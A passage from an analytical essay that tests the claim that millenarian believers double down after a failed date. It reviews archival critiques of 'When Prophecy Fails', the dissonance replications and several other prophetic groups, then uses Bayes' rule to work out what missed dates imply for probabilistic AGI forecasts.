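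According to Festinger, the group made one "brief spurt" of effort to attract followers in August and September 1954 and then withdrew into secrecy. Kelly found a much longer campaign. In April, Martin received messages telling her to share what she was learning and to look for followers. In May, Charles published one of these messages in a magazine called *Roundhouse*. It told the psychic who had received it, almost certainly Martin, to gather people together as often as possible and tell them about the coming of the Saucer People. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that apparently none of the more than fifty recipients of Charles's August letter had published it, but *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a sequel in October. The August letter also announced a book of Martin's teachings.

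The observers knew much of this. Don Salzman, a paid observer, noted that the aliens had supposedly made Lillian the group's secretary, with the job of sending Martin's messages to every flying-saucer club in the country she could reach. Charles was to organise the publicity. Martin complained to the researchers that the police were watching her because of her work with high-school students. Festinger and Schachter described a long session in which Charles and others tried to win over five visiting boys. Charles told the boys that only 144,000 people would be saved and added, "You see, that's pretty select, isn't it?"

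Some of the other evidence is more ambiguous. On 18 December Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", and according to the next day's notes, Martin handed callers over to "lieutenants". But the saucers had already failed to come on the 17th, so the researchers could treat this activity as a response to disappointment, as they did in the book. Kelly objects that they moved the dividing line to suit the theory. In early December Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the researchers used his visit as an example of how little the group recruited. When an Air Force sergeant visited on 18 December, she lectured him for more than an hour and a half, and they used this as an example of how much the group recruited.

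A careful count of all the recruiting before and after 21 December might still show a rise, and ringing the newspapers was new behaviour. But Kelly offers a simpler explanation for the calls. Before the date, the believers were busy preparing to leave the planet and saw little point in talking to reporters who mocked them. Afterwards they were still on Earth and wanted to give their side. Marsh Ray, an observer who arrived on Christmas Day, wrote that no recruitment process seemed to be under way. Whatever happened in the four days after the 21st, the evidence about the months before December contradicts the book's account of a quiet group that turned evangelical.

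### Brother Henry

The three psychologists said they had influenced the group as little as possible, though they admitted their presence must have had some effect. Critics had long pointed out that researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the members. The notes show that several of these researchers and observers took an active part in the group.

Elizabeth Williams, who observed the Laugheads in Michigan, introduced herself with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. When she saw how much this impressed people, she emphasized the flood more each time she told the story. Martin took the arrival of Williams and a fellow observer, Frank Nall, as independent confirmation of her prophecy. Williams also held sessions of fake automatic writing for an East Lansing group member she disliked.

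Riecken went further. Martin called him "Brother Henry", a title she had given nobody else. According to another observer's notes, the whole group sat meditating one day in November until he arrived, then asked whether he had a message for them. Shortly before the flood date, Martin received a message naming him the favourite son of God, though Kelly used ChatGPT to read its faded handwriting. Riecken told one member that he belonged to two cosmic brotherhoods. He wrote that he could have "taken over the movement" if he had had any kind of message to bring.

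On the night of 20 December, after the visitor failed to come, Riecken pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed. Martin produced a new message to explain the failure, which Riecken called "pretty dense" before walking out. Charles followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Charles answered much as dissonance theory would predict, saying that he had "cut every bridge" and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside, apparently ecstatic, and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin "brightened up fantastically" at this, Festinger noted, and she started writing what became the Christmas message.

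Kelly argues that Riecken was the driving force behind Martin's despair, Charles's speech and the Christmas message. The case is strongest for the speech, which directly answered Riecken's plea. It is weaker for the message, because Martin had already tried to explain away the failure before Riecken left the house. She was looking for an excuse without his encouragement, even if he helped her find a better one. Kelly also writes in the abstract that Riecken later admitted having "precipitated" the climactic events of the study. In the notes from that night, Riecken used that word about "quite a scene inside of the house" after he left, which is a smaller claim.

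The interference continued after the prophesied date. In January 1955 Riecken announced that he was the "earthly verifier", who would compare members' accounts with what the Space Brothers already knew, and so got everyone to sit for an interview. He used this authority to examine a box of Martin's sealed prophecies, put a magical seal on it and left it with Salzman, his own paid observer. In the book, a sincere believer called Mark keeps the box and cannot bring himself to break the seal, even though it contains papers of his that he wants. The psychologists offered this as an example of faith surviving disconfirmation. The story appears to be invented, and it is the hardest item in the archive to explain as an honest mistake.

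Williams and Nall also helped stop a child-welfare inquiry. Charles's sister had worried that he and his wife were neglecting their children, and a university psychologist visited the house. Williams identified herself to the psychologist as a covert researcher with the backing of senior staff, and the psychologist's superiors told her to drop the case. This is a serious breach of ethics, but it is less relevant to what the group believed.

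Kelly concludes that the misrepresentations were intentional. The notes show that the researchers knew about the recruiting and their own influence, and left much of both out. It is harder to say whether they thought their conclusion was false, since people committed to a theory can read their own notes in its favour. Kelly remarks that if dissonance theory is right, scholars may be slow to reconsider the book. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter may have been slow to reconsider too, since they were strongly committed to their own prediction. Kelly asks whether any of them still believed it when they published, but has no answer.

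### What became of the belief

Festinger's two books contradict each other about how strongly the group believed. In 1956 he and his colleagues counted 33 people who had attended meetings in East Lansing. They described eight as heavily committed and seven as somewhat doubtful, and thought the other eighteen could "hardly be called members". They also described followers who left before the final deadline, including one who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never returned. In 1957 Festinger wrote that Martin's group of 25 to 30 people "believed completely" in the messages, that scepticism was "quite rare" and that conviction did not seem to waver after the prophecy failed, "at least on the surface".

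Kelly treats the departures as evidence against the central claim of the 1956 book, but they are weaker evidence than he suggests, because the hypothesis allowed for weakly committed members to leave. They are strong evidence against the 1957 version, which Festinger used to launch his general theory and which included hardly any such members.

The evidence about Martin is more mixed than Kelly's word "recanted" suggests. In 1955 she told Gray Barker, editor of the magazine *The Saucerian*, that "she really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Charles told him, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Martin's statement is hard to reconcile with the night she repeatedly sent people out to her garden to meet a saucer. Charles reinterpreted the prediction, suggesting that it had come true in a different sense from the one first stated. Neither admitted a mistake. Martin came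 closer within two years, when she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm, whatever messages they received.

But Kelly has good evidence that neither of them was still promoting the prophecy. Martin later took the name Sister Thedra and taught new followers, who published 24 volumes of her teachings. None of the volumes describes or defends the flood prediction or mentions the Christmas message. One alludes vaguely to the publicity of those years, which its compilers admit they know little about. A student who learned to channel at one of her gatherings in 1986 had never heard of the episode. In February 1955, Lillian published an article in *Mystic Magazine* about the symbols in alien footprints. It didn't mention the flood, although the editor introduced her by mentioning her connection with Martin. She may have written it too soon after December for the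 omission to mean much, but neither she nor Charles seems to have taken up the subject again.

Silence is better evidence that people stopped preaching a belief than that they stopped holding it. Police involvement also makes the group's collapse hard to interpret. The warrant came five days after the failed date, and the researchers thought the movement might have grown without the legal trouble, but nobody can know. Notes from the house where Martin hid afterwards suggest that faith was already weakening. One young follower said that the younger people "felt let down", and Martin asked anxiously whether Charles had sounded as if he was "selling out". Members gave money for Martin's escape and living expenses, though Ray wrote that this was not a contribution to the cause.

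### What the believers kept

Martin and the Laugheads continued to believe in flying saucers. They went on to study messages from space in Latin America with another occult writer, and Martin channelled for the rest of her life. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, told The Debrief in *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025) that Kelly should have paid more attention to this. He thinks their commitment to UFO belief deepened despite the failed prophecy, and that a focus on proselytising is "a bit narrow". He agrees that the infiltration raised ethical problems.

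Kelly answers that Festinger and his colleagues used a narrower test. They expected Miller's followers to abandon only the teaching that Christ would return in October 1844, not Christianity itself. By the same standard, the test for Martin's followers is whether they kept believing her prophecy and the Christmas message, since they had believed in saucers and psychics before they met her. The Laugheads had lost a university job over such beliefs before they heard of her. They were deeply committed from the start, so the claim that their belief "deepened" is hard to support.

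That standard is right for the book, but it is too lenient on Martin. She had received the flood warning by automatic writing, from the same beings who sent all her other messages. When it proved false, she had reason to trust the whole channel less, but she went on trusting it for decades. The Laugheads changed prophets but also kept trusting the method. In May 1955, less than five months after the flood date, they and their eldest daughter waited for another saucer on the word of a Detroit medium called Neva Dell Hunter.

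So Martin and her closest followers gave up a date and a story about why it had failed, but kept believing in the messages from space, which the failure should have discredited. In a review of the research, the sociologist of religion Lorne Dawson (1999) noted that scholars were mixing up two questions: whether groups try to convert others after a failed prophecy, and whether groups survive at all. Martin's group did not survive, but she remained confident in the messages. Whether that counts as doubling down depends on which belief a critic had in mind.

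### Dissonance in the laboratory

Most of the evidence for cognitive dissonance comes from experiments, so the flaws in *When Prophecy Fails* don't by themselves refute the theory. In the most common kind of experiment, called induced compliance, researchers get people to write an essay arguing for something they oppose, then measure whether they have come to like it more. According to the theory, people who feel they chose to write the essay should change their minds more than people who were told to, because those who were told to can blame the experimenter and feel no conflict.

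*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect with 30 participants, ten in each group. The replication recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and the journal approved the design before anyone collected data. At most laboratories the topic was a rise in tuition fees. One group of students wrote arguments for the rise after an experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A second group wrote the same arguments after simply being told to begin. A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other policies that a university committee might consider. Most students had given their opinion of the fee rise at least a week earlier.

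| Average answer | Wrote for the rise, free to refuse | Wrote for the rise, told to | Wrote on other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the rise afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| How conflicted they felt while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

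The reminder worked, in that students who heard it felt freer. It made no difference to their opinions. Psychologists usually report such a comparison as

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD,

the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. For the two groups that argued for the fee rise, d was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Earlier experiments of this kind had averaged 0.81 in one meta-analysis. With 2,791 students left in those two groups after exclusions, the sample was easily large enough to find a much smaller effect than that.

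Students who argued for the rise came to favor it slightly more than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26). Vaidis and colleagues think this may fit Festinger's original idea, in which inconsistency matters regardless of free choice. Students who argued against their own opinion also felt more conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But they may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. And among those who had freely argued for the rise, the most conflicted ended up liking it least, which does not fit easily with a theory in which discomfort drives the change.

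Defenders of the theory concentrated on the students who received the plain instruction. These students' average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so they may also have felt free enough to experience dissonance, which would leave the experiment without a proper comparison. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), from the replication team, answer that the instructed groups felt even freer in nine earlier experiments that psychologists had counted as support for the theory. Most of the roughly one hundred earlier experiments they list had fewer than 25 people per group, and none had an analysis plan registered in advance. They accept that they have not disproved the theory, which also rests on other experimental methods, but warn that it allows people so many ways to reduce their discomfort that it risks becoming impossible to refute.

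The argument reached a wider public in 2025, when a New Yorker article asked whether cognitive dissonance is real and drew on both the failed replication and the Martin case. In a reply, *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, the psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of the theory's leading defenders, complained that the article had ignored thousands of pieces of evidence. He also wrote that Festinger and his colleagues never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last forever, only that it would happen under their five conditions. That is a fair reading of the hypothesis, but it is a weaker defence of the Martin study, because the psychologists chose the group thinking it met those conditions and claimed to have seen lasting faith in it.

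A preprint, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, tries to widen the evidence with research on military conscription and fraternity hazing alongside the new work on the Martin archive. Conscripts and new fraternity members are useful comparisons because they endure real hardship, whereas a student who spends five minutes defending higher fees has much less to justify than Charles Laughead had. Dissonance theory implies that people who have suffered for a group should value it more.

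### Premise 2 without the Martin group

Even if dissonance theory is entirely right, it doesn't follow that people double down when a prophecy fails, because giving up the belief also removes the conflict. The theory predicts that people will look for relief, but not how they will find it. To reach premise 2, a critic also needs the five conditions, which are supposed to determine when believers hold on and recruit. The Martin group was the main example used to support them. But in 1954, several of the people who best met the conditions held on for a few days, with a researcher encouraging them, and soon stopped preaching the prophecy.

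A critic therefore can't cite *When Prophecy Fails* to show what AGI forecasters will do after a missed date, nor can the forecasters' defenders use the archive to show the opposite. Researchers made up a third of the group, one of them acted as a prophet on the decisive night, and the police scattered everyone within a week, so the group's collapse is poor evidence of how believers behave when left alone. Premise 2 has to rest on other movements, and Kelly argues in a separate survey of them that failed prophecies often end the movements that made them.

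## What happened to other groups after a failed date

Leland Jensen's followers in Montana gave researchers an unusually good chance to repeat the Martin study. Jensen, a 67-year-old chiropractor, predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of humanity within an hour. He said that after twenty years of famine and upheaval, God would set up his kingdom on Earth. Jensen had once been a well-known teacher of the Baha'i Faith, which expelled him in 1960. His group called itself the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant.

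The sociologist Robert Balch and his colleagues Farnsworth and Wilkins began attending the group's events about a month before the date, with Jensen's permission. They spent the night of the 29th in three of its shelters and interviewed 41 followers over the next six months. In *When the Bombs Drop* (1983), they judged that the group met all five of Festinger's conditions. By his theory, its members should have held their beliefs more firmly and recruited harder, but they did neither.

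### Recruiting after the date

The members had a lot at stake. About 150 people in Montana, Wyoming, Colorado and Arkansas planned to go into shelters. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen, and many had run up large bills building shelters. Jensen had written that any religion unable to name the day and hour of the war "lacks Divine Guidance". His followers were also experienced recruiters who held a series of introductory evenings for newcomers and had a manual for teachers and a public-speaking club.

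In the communal shelter in Missoula, where Jensen lived, hardly anyone seemed to notice when 5:55 passed. People slipped out past a door that nobody had finished fitting. At about half past eight a large group, including Balch, went to a restaurant and ate much of the meal in silence. Two-thirds of the people in the shelter had left by midnight.

Jensen moved the war to 7 May, and then suggested 22 or 23 May, by which time nobody seemed to believe him. He later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws". On 16 May he urged his followers to "Teach as you never have before!" and brought a box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took one. About 80 people had come to the group's feast on the eve of the predicted war, 36 came on 16 May, and 11 came on 27 September. Some of the 80 were only friends and relatives of believers, so attendance fell more than committed membership did. But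 the introductory evenings stopped, and hardly anyone tried to win converts all summer. Recruiting had picked up again by 1982, and the keenest recruiters were people who had joined after the failed date.

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden had already described a calmer case in 1962. They studied a Pentecostal church whose leader, Mrs Shepard, made prophecies that seemed to foretell nuclear war. One 4 July, 135 members went into shelters about fifty miles from a city they expected to be bombed, and 103 of them stayed for 42 days, until Mrs Shepard told them to come out. A few hours later she asked the congregation whether they had had victory, and they answered, "Yes, praise the Lord!" The members had expected to lead a worldwide evangelical campaign after the war, but they made no effort to win converts when they emerged, even though reporters were waiting.

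Kelly cites Hardyck and Braden's study of Mrs Shepard's church as a failed replication of Festinger, and his brief summary implies that the members also lost their conviction. But Balch and colleagues report that the members remained firm in their beliefs, as does the historian of American religion J. Gordon Melton in his review of such cases, *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985). If they are right, the church is the best example of conviction surviving a failed date. However, Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews held afterwards, and Balch found such interviews unreliable in Montana, where some of Jensen's followers who had presented themselves as true believers in April were insisting in May that they had always had doubts.

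Balch and colleagues think the two groups reacted differently because of how their leaders behaved in the first few days. Mrs Shepard's shelters had an intercom, so she could answer doubts as they arose, and her members faced the press together. Jensen had no plan for keeping in touch with his followers, who were scattered over four states and did not meet for more than two weeks. Balch's third example, Martin's quick response to the failed flood, is much weaker evidence now that the archive shows Riecken's part in it. The other two cases make the hypothesis plausible but leave it largely untested.

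Jehovah's Witnesses are a much larger example. In 1966 the Watch Tower Society, which runs the movement, published a book with a chronological table in which 6,000 years of human history ended in 1975. The book suggested that Christ's thousand-year reign might begin then. According to Watchtower Documents' *1975 New Information*, which collects the Society's statements on the subject, the Society's writers warned members against being too specific about the date but also published a good deal that encouraged them to look forward to it.

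Singelenberg's *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff* (1989) found that Dutch Witnesses preached much more in the years before 1975 and cut back by a similar amount afterwards. Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 study of the movement, which had already outlived several predicted dates, also found that failed predictions reduced its preaching. The worldwide totals in JWfacts' *Worldwide Watchtower Statistics* show the same pattern. The last column below gives the hours per person.

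| Year | Average number preaching | Hours preached | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1.06 million | 171 million | 161 |
| 1973 | 1.66 million | 300 million | 181 |
| 1975 | 2.06 million | 382 million | 185 |
| 1976 | 2.14 million | 342 million | 160 |
| 1978 | 2.09 million | 290 million | 139 |
| 1980 | 2.18 million | 339 million | 156 |
| 1982 | 2.34 million | 385 million | 164 |

JWfacts is a critics' site, but its figure for the 1976 peak, 2,248,390 preachers, matches the Society's own history. Between 1975 and 1978, preaching hours fell by 24% while the number of people preaching hardly changed. That number doesn't show how many Witnesses left, because new converts replaced some of them. Christianity Today's *Jehovah's Witnesses Are Killer Cult Says Defector* reports that baptisms fell by a third in 1976, after the date had helped attract people for years.

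According to Watchtower's official history, disappointment over 1975 "perhaps" helped to cause the decline. The history mentions other factors but does not name them. The Society responded in 1979 with articles urging members to preach from house to house. By 1982 the Witnesses were preaching for more hours than in 1975, and by 1992 they numbered more than four million.

The failed date set back the movement's growth for several years, but the movement recovered. Neither the setback nor the slow recovery fits Festinger's prediction of a burst of recruiting straight after the failure. Singelenberg doubts that his prediction applies, because the Society had worded the prophecy too ambiguously for events to refute it clearly.

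Recruiting is only one sign of belief, however. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) criticizes scholars for counting Festinger as right only if believers win converts after a failure. Six months after the date, Balch found only four defectors among the Missoula believers, although most of the others had stopped attending feasts. Finding out what happened to the belief itself requires looking at how people explained the failure to one another.

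### Ways of explaining a failure

After his predicted date failed, William Miller told his fellow believers, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment." Melton estimates that there were about 50,000 Millerites and says that few were ready to admit error as fully as Miller did.

Hiram Edson, who led the Millerites in Port Gibson, New York, waited with his group in a barn for the Second Coming until midnight on 22 October 1844. At dawn some of them went home. Edson prayed with the others until they felt sure that God would show them their mistake, and they then set out to comfort other disappointed believers. On the way, Edson thought about the Millerites' image of Christ as a high priest stepping out of the temple in heaven to greet his people. He reread the Letter to the Hebrews and decided that Miller had been right about the day but wrong about the event. He now believed that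 Christ had gone into the inner room of the temple on 22 October and had work to do there before returning to Earth.

Those who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists. Other Millerites recalculated and chose new dates, including 1854, and believers in that date later formed the Advent Christian Church. Each new date attracted fewer people than the one before. Still others gave up on dates and expected Christ soon.

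Nobody in this dispute offers a count of the Millerites who left. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter wrote that the movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton joked in reply that nobody had told the "several million present-day Millerites." But a church that wins converts for 140 years can grow from a few members to millions, so its present size doesn't show that most of the 50,000 Millerites stayed.

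According to Melton's summary, Zygmunt in 1972 sorted groups' explanations for a failed prophecy into three kinds: the group got the date wrong, some force inside or outside the group interfered, or the prophecy came true, at least in part. Melton thinks groups may try the first for a while but usually end up with the third, which he calls spiritualisation, in which they claim the event took place where only believers could perceive it. He adds a social response, reaffirmation, in which members gather to pray, sing and encourage one another. Some people leave, and published cases also include other explanations.

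| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened invisibly | The Universal Link, a network of spirit mediums, expected a visible atomic event by Christmas 1967. A year later one member wrote of a "great Cosmic release" that was under way. | No noticeable increase in recruiting |
| A new date | Some Millerites chose 1854 | Fewer believers with each date |
| An error of calculation | Neal Chase, Jensen's deputy, predicted the bombing of New York for November 1992. After the World Trade Center bombing three months later, he found a biblical "season" to add. | More dates, which members largely ignored |
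| The group prevented it | Martin's Christmas message | The group scattered within days |
| Reaffirming ties | Mrs Shepard's church gathered to testify hours after leaving the shelters | Belief reportedly firm, no recruiting |
| Leaving | Jensen's followers in Arkansas | All had left by the end of the summer |

Groups seldom choose just one response to a failed date. Within weeks of 29 April, Jensen reset the date twice. He also said that calls from reporters as far away as Australia had fulfilled a verse in Revelation about an angel pouring a bowl of wrath into the air, that a Soviet satellite armed with nuclear weapons had gone up at the predicted minute, and that Noah too had been wrong about the flood at first. His followers liked the comparison with Noah best, and most of them doubted the satellite claim.

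Reinterpreting a failed prophecy as a spiritual event can save it, but setting a new date exposes it to failure again. In 1814 Joanna Southcott, an English prophet with a large following, announced at 64 that she would give birth to a divine child called Shiloh. She showed signs of pregnancy, and several doctors said she was pregnant, but no child came and she died soon afterwards. A disciple, George Turner, explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and Melton says that most of her followers stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820, and lost his credibility when this didn't happen. The leadership passed to John Wroe, who said that Shiloh would come after a period of testing, without saying how long it would last. Groups descended from Wroe's followers still existed when Melton wrote in 1985.

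The American radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that the rapture, in which Christ would take believers up to heaven, would happen on 21 May 2011. When it didn't, he said the physical rapture would come on 21 October.

Balch kept studying Jensen's group long enough to see how it responded to repeated failure. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, count twenty dates that Jensen and Chase set for Armageddon or lesser disasters by 1995. Most of the later dates were for a nuclear bomb in New York. The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have predicted. After each failure they sent out press releases, including to the Vatican and the United Nations, insisting that they had been right. Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record!" in 1994, after at least seven of his dates for New York had failed.

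Their followers, by contrast, took the predictions less seriously over time. They had dug shelters in 1980, but they made almost no preparations when Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would strike the Earth in 1986. Some began making excuses before the date instead of after it, saying that Jensen was "only a man" or that God might be testing them again. By the 1990s one of Jensen's staunchest supporters was advising newcomers "not to lay any stock in" Chase's predictions, and a former officer of the group thought that most members would be shocked if one came true. Members still professed belief in Jensen, but they put their energy into a choir, a television show and a twelve-person governing council that followed formal parliamentary procedure. The group probably had fewer than a hundred members by then.

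These followers never renounced the doctrine that nuclear war would precede God's kingdom, but they stopped acting as if the war were about to happen, so they don't fit easily under "doubling down" or "giving up". A poll of the group's stated beliefs would not have shown the change.

Jehovah's Witnesses have had a long series of dates, including 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975. *How Prophecy Succeeds* argues that the movement revised its dates mainly because its understanding of biblical chronology changed, and that its members use prophecy more to find God's plan in history than to predict the future. Members may see it that way, but when a new chronology appears after the old date has passed, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether the new chronology or the failed date caused the change.

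### How many groups survive

Melton's review has been influential partly because it presents survival as normal. "Times of testing tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups," he wrote. He argued that outsiders overrate the importance of a prediction, because a group is also held together by its rituals, friendships and general view of the world. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, was more cautious about the Martin study but agreed that many groups survive. His table of thirteen groups has only one plain "No" in the survival column.

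Kelly (2023) raises two objections to this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, a survey published in 2025 in a journal volume dated 2023.

The first is survivorship bias, the error of judging from groups that lasted long enough for someone to study them. Suppose 100 groups announce a date and 70 of them fall apart within a year. A later scholar hears about six in ten of the surviving groups, because they have buildings, newsletters and members to interview, but only one in ten of the rest. She finds 18 survivors and 7 failures, and reports that 72% of groups survive when the true rate is 30%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but every historian who starts from existing churches and works backwards has this problem to some degree. Balch and Festinger avoided it by starting their observations before the predicted date.

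Kelly's second objection is that several of the groups the two reviewers cited had not survived. Melton offered five examples of survival. By Kelly's account, two of them disintegrated immediately, one lost a great many members, and the fate of another is impossible to verify, which leaves one. Both reviewers counted Martin's group as a survivor. Dawson also counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, although his source acknowledged that it was already defunct. Kelly concludes that the most common outcome in the published cases is that the group ends.

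The recheck seriously weakens the older view, since a review can't use dissolved groups as evidence that groups survive failed prophecies. Kelly's own conclusion is less secure than this criticism.

Small fringe groups often collapse even without a failed prophecy. Kelly quotes the historian Greg Eghigian, who found that some local flying-saucer clubs of the period lasted only a few months before personality clashes and quarrels over rank broke them up. To show that failed prophecies are fatal, as his title claims, Kelly would need to show that groups with a failed date die faster than similar groups without one. Jensen's followers quarrelled bitterly in the summer of 1980 over such things as borrowed tools and doors left open, and the failed date may well have caused it. But those who left usually gave other reasons. In the 1990s, when the group had stopped caring about dates, it lost members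 faster than before, over doctrine and the governing council's interference in their private lives.

Whether a group survived a failed date depends on what one counts. Jensen's sect still had 66 members in Montana and fewer than twenty elsewhere in 1994, fourteen years after the bombs it predicted did not fall, so it would count as a survivor. But its Wyoming and Arkansas branches disbanded after 1980, and only about three people in Colorado kept the faith through that first summer. Someone counting branches would find that most of them failed. The Catholic Apostolic Church is hard to classify for a different reason. According to Conway Hall, its members expected Christ between 1838 and 1855 and made no arrangements for appointing clergy after his return. The church continued after those dates but later died out because of the prophecy.

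Neither side has shown what share of all groups survive a failed date, and perhaps nobody can. In these cases, people left in large numbers even where the group carried on, which is easy to miss when a group is described as having survived.

### Where the date came from

Kelly also found that groups are more likely to survive a failed date when the date comes from a source many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when it comes from a personal revelation or from a leader who claims to be divine or psychic.

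This may be because a Millerite could conclude that Miller had misread the Book of Daniel and still keep his faith in the book. Someone who accepted a flood date because they believed beings from space had dictated it to Dorothy Martin had to conclude that the source itself, either Martin or the beings, was wrong. Melton makes the related point that Christian groups can fall back on the idea that humans are poor at understanding God's plans.

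Jensen claimed to be a figure foretold in the Bible, and he staked his teaching on his own date. Outside Montana, most of his followers stopped believing in him. Those in Missoula turned to the general Baha'i teachings, which were more than a century old, and said they had neglected them while preparing for the war. Chase later relied on the same distinction between a leader's own claims and older teachings. "We can't be false prophets because we don't claim to be prophets," he said, since they only interpreted what was already in the Bible.

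Southcott is a counterexample if Melton is right that most of her followers stayed, because her announcement came from her own visions, though she tied it to verses in Revelation. Size and habits may also have protected some groups as much as the source of the date did, and Kelly has too few cases to separate the two. Groups that rely on the Bible often begin with a church, a body of doctrine and members who would have kept worshipping together anyway. The Witnesses had more than two million members and a publishing house when 1975 passed. Mrs Shepard delivered her own prophecies, but to a close-knit Pentecostal church that also studied the Bible.

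### What premise 2 can claim

Researchers found no rise in recruiting by ordinary members just after a failed date in Jensen's group, Mrs Shepard's church, the Universal Link or the Jehovah's Witnesses. Conviction is harder to measure. It apparently held in Mrs Shepard's church and sank in Jensen's group, where followers in different states reacted differently to the same failure. Premise 2 is that millenarian movements double down after a failed date. That is one possible response, but it is uncommon in these studies, where members commonly leave or stay on while losing interest in the dates.

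There is only limited evidence for the narrower claim that leaders keep defending failed dates. Jensen and Chase defended theirs long after their followers had lost interest, and a person who has publicly made a prediction has more to lose by admitting it was wrong. But both men came from one small sect, and Miller, the most famous of these leaders, admitted his mistake.

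## What a missed date proves about a probabilistic forecast

The Millerites were certain that the Second Coming would happen on 22 October 1844. A probabilistic forecaster instead spreads the chance of an event over many years. At the end of December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. If it hasn't arrived by mid-2027, that will be the outcome Lifland thought 90% likely. Even its absence in mid-2032 would be an outcome he thought as likely as not.

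A forecaster can miss by a little or by a lot. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability based on evidence, gives the size of the miss.

### How much one miss counts

Suppose a reader can't choose between two views. On the short view, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. On the long view, it has a 5% chance. She finds them equally credible, and then 2030 ends with no AGI. She should multiply her credence in each view by the chance it gave to what happened, and divide by the total:

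P(short view | no AGI) = (0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 / 0.725 ≈ 34%.

The short view is now less likely but still plausible. If its holders had given AGI by 2030 a 90% chance, the first term would be 0.5 × 0.10, and her credence in the short view would drop to about 10%. The table shows what her credence should be if they had given other probabilities, with the long view's probability fixed at 5%.

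| Chance of AGI by 2030 on the short view | Her credence in that view if AGI doesn't come | Her credence in that view if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |
| 99% | 1% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 95% |

People who claim near certainty gain very little when they are right (95% against 91%) and lose almost everything when they are wrong. A prophet is in the bottom row. Because he had ruled the outcome out, he can't lower his confidence a little after the date. He has to give up the belief or change what it meant.

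The table also applies to sceptics. If AGI does come by 2030, anyone who gave it 5% loses far more than the 50% forecaster would have lost from a miss. This happened to the superforecasters who gave the mathematics gold medal a 2.3% chance. A reader who had been equally confident in them and in a forecaster who said 50% should have ended up about 96% confident in the latter.

The reader's initial confidence matters as well. Someone who was 90% confident in the short view should still be about 83% confident after the 50% date passes. To a critic she may look like a believer ignoring a failed prophecy, although she has lowered her confidence exactly as much as the evidence warrants. If more such dates pass without AGI, she should keep lowering it.

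### Why dates slip

Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, like a number coming up on a roulette wheel. Then the expected wait stays the same however long people have already waited. A forecaster whose median is ten years away should say 2036 in 2026 and, if AGI still hasn't arrived, 2046 in 2036, without having changed her view of the yearly chance. People have long joked that AI is always twenty years away, and under this assumption a forecaster could consistently keep saying so.

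But she is entitled to a gap that never changes only if she is certain of the yearly chance, and nobody is. Take a forecaster who is unsure. She gives half her credence to a rate under which the median is three years away (about a 21% chance each year) and half to a rate under which it is thirty years away (about 2.3% each year). The chance that AGI has still not arrived after *t* years is

S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t/3) + ½ × 2^(−t/30).

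Her median is the *t* at which S(t) equals one half. At 7.8 years the two powers of 2 are 0.165 and 0.835, which add up to 1, so her median is about 7.8 years away. After waiting *w* years in vain, her new median is *d* years further on, where

S(w + d) / S(w) = ½.

For a wait of six years, S(6) is 0.560. S(25.3) is 0.280, half of that, so *d* is about 19.3.

| Years waited without AGI | Credence in the faster rate | Years still to go to the median | Median, in years from the start |
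|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 35% | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 22% | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| 12 | 8% | 26.6 | 38.6 |
| 30 | 0.2% | 29.9 | 59.9 |

Over the first six years, her median date moves later by more than seventeen years. She has used the same formula throughout, though anyone who compared only her two dates might accuse her of postponing her prediction. The date moves so far because each year without the event makes the faster rate less believable. Eventually she is almost sure of the slower rate, and from then on her median date moves later by about one year each year.

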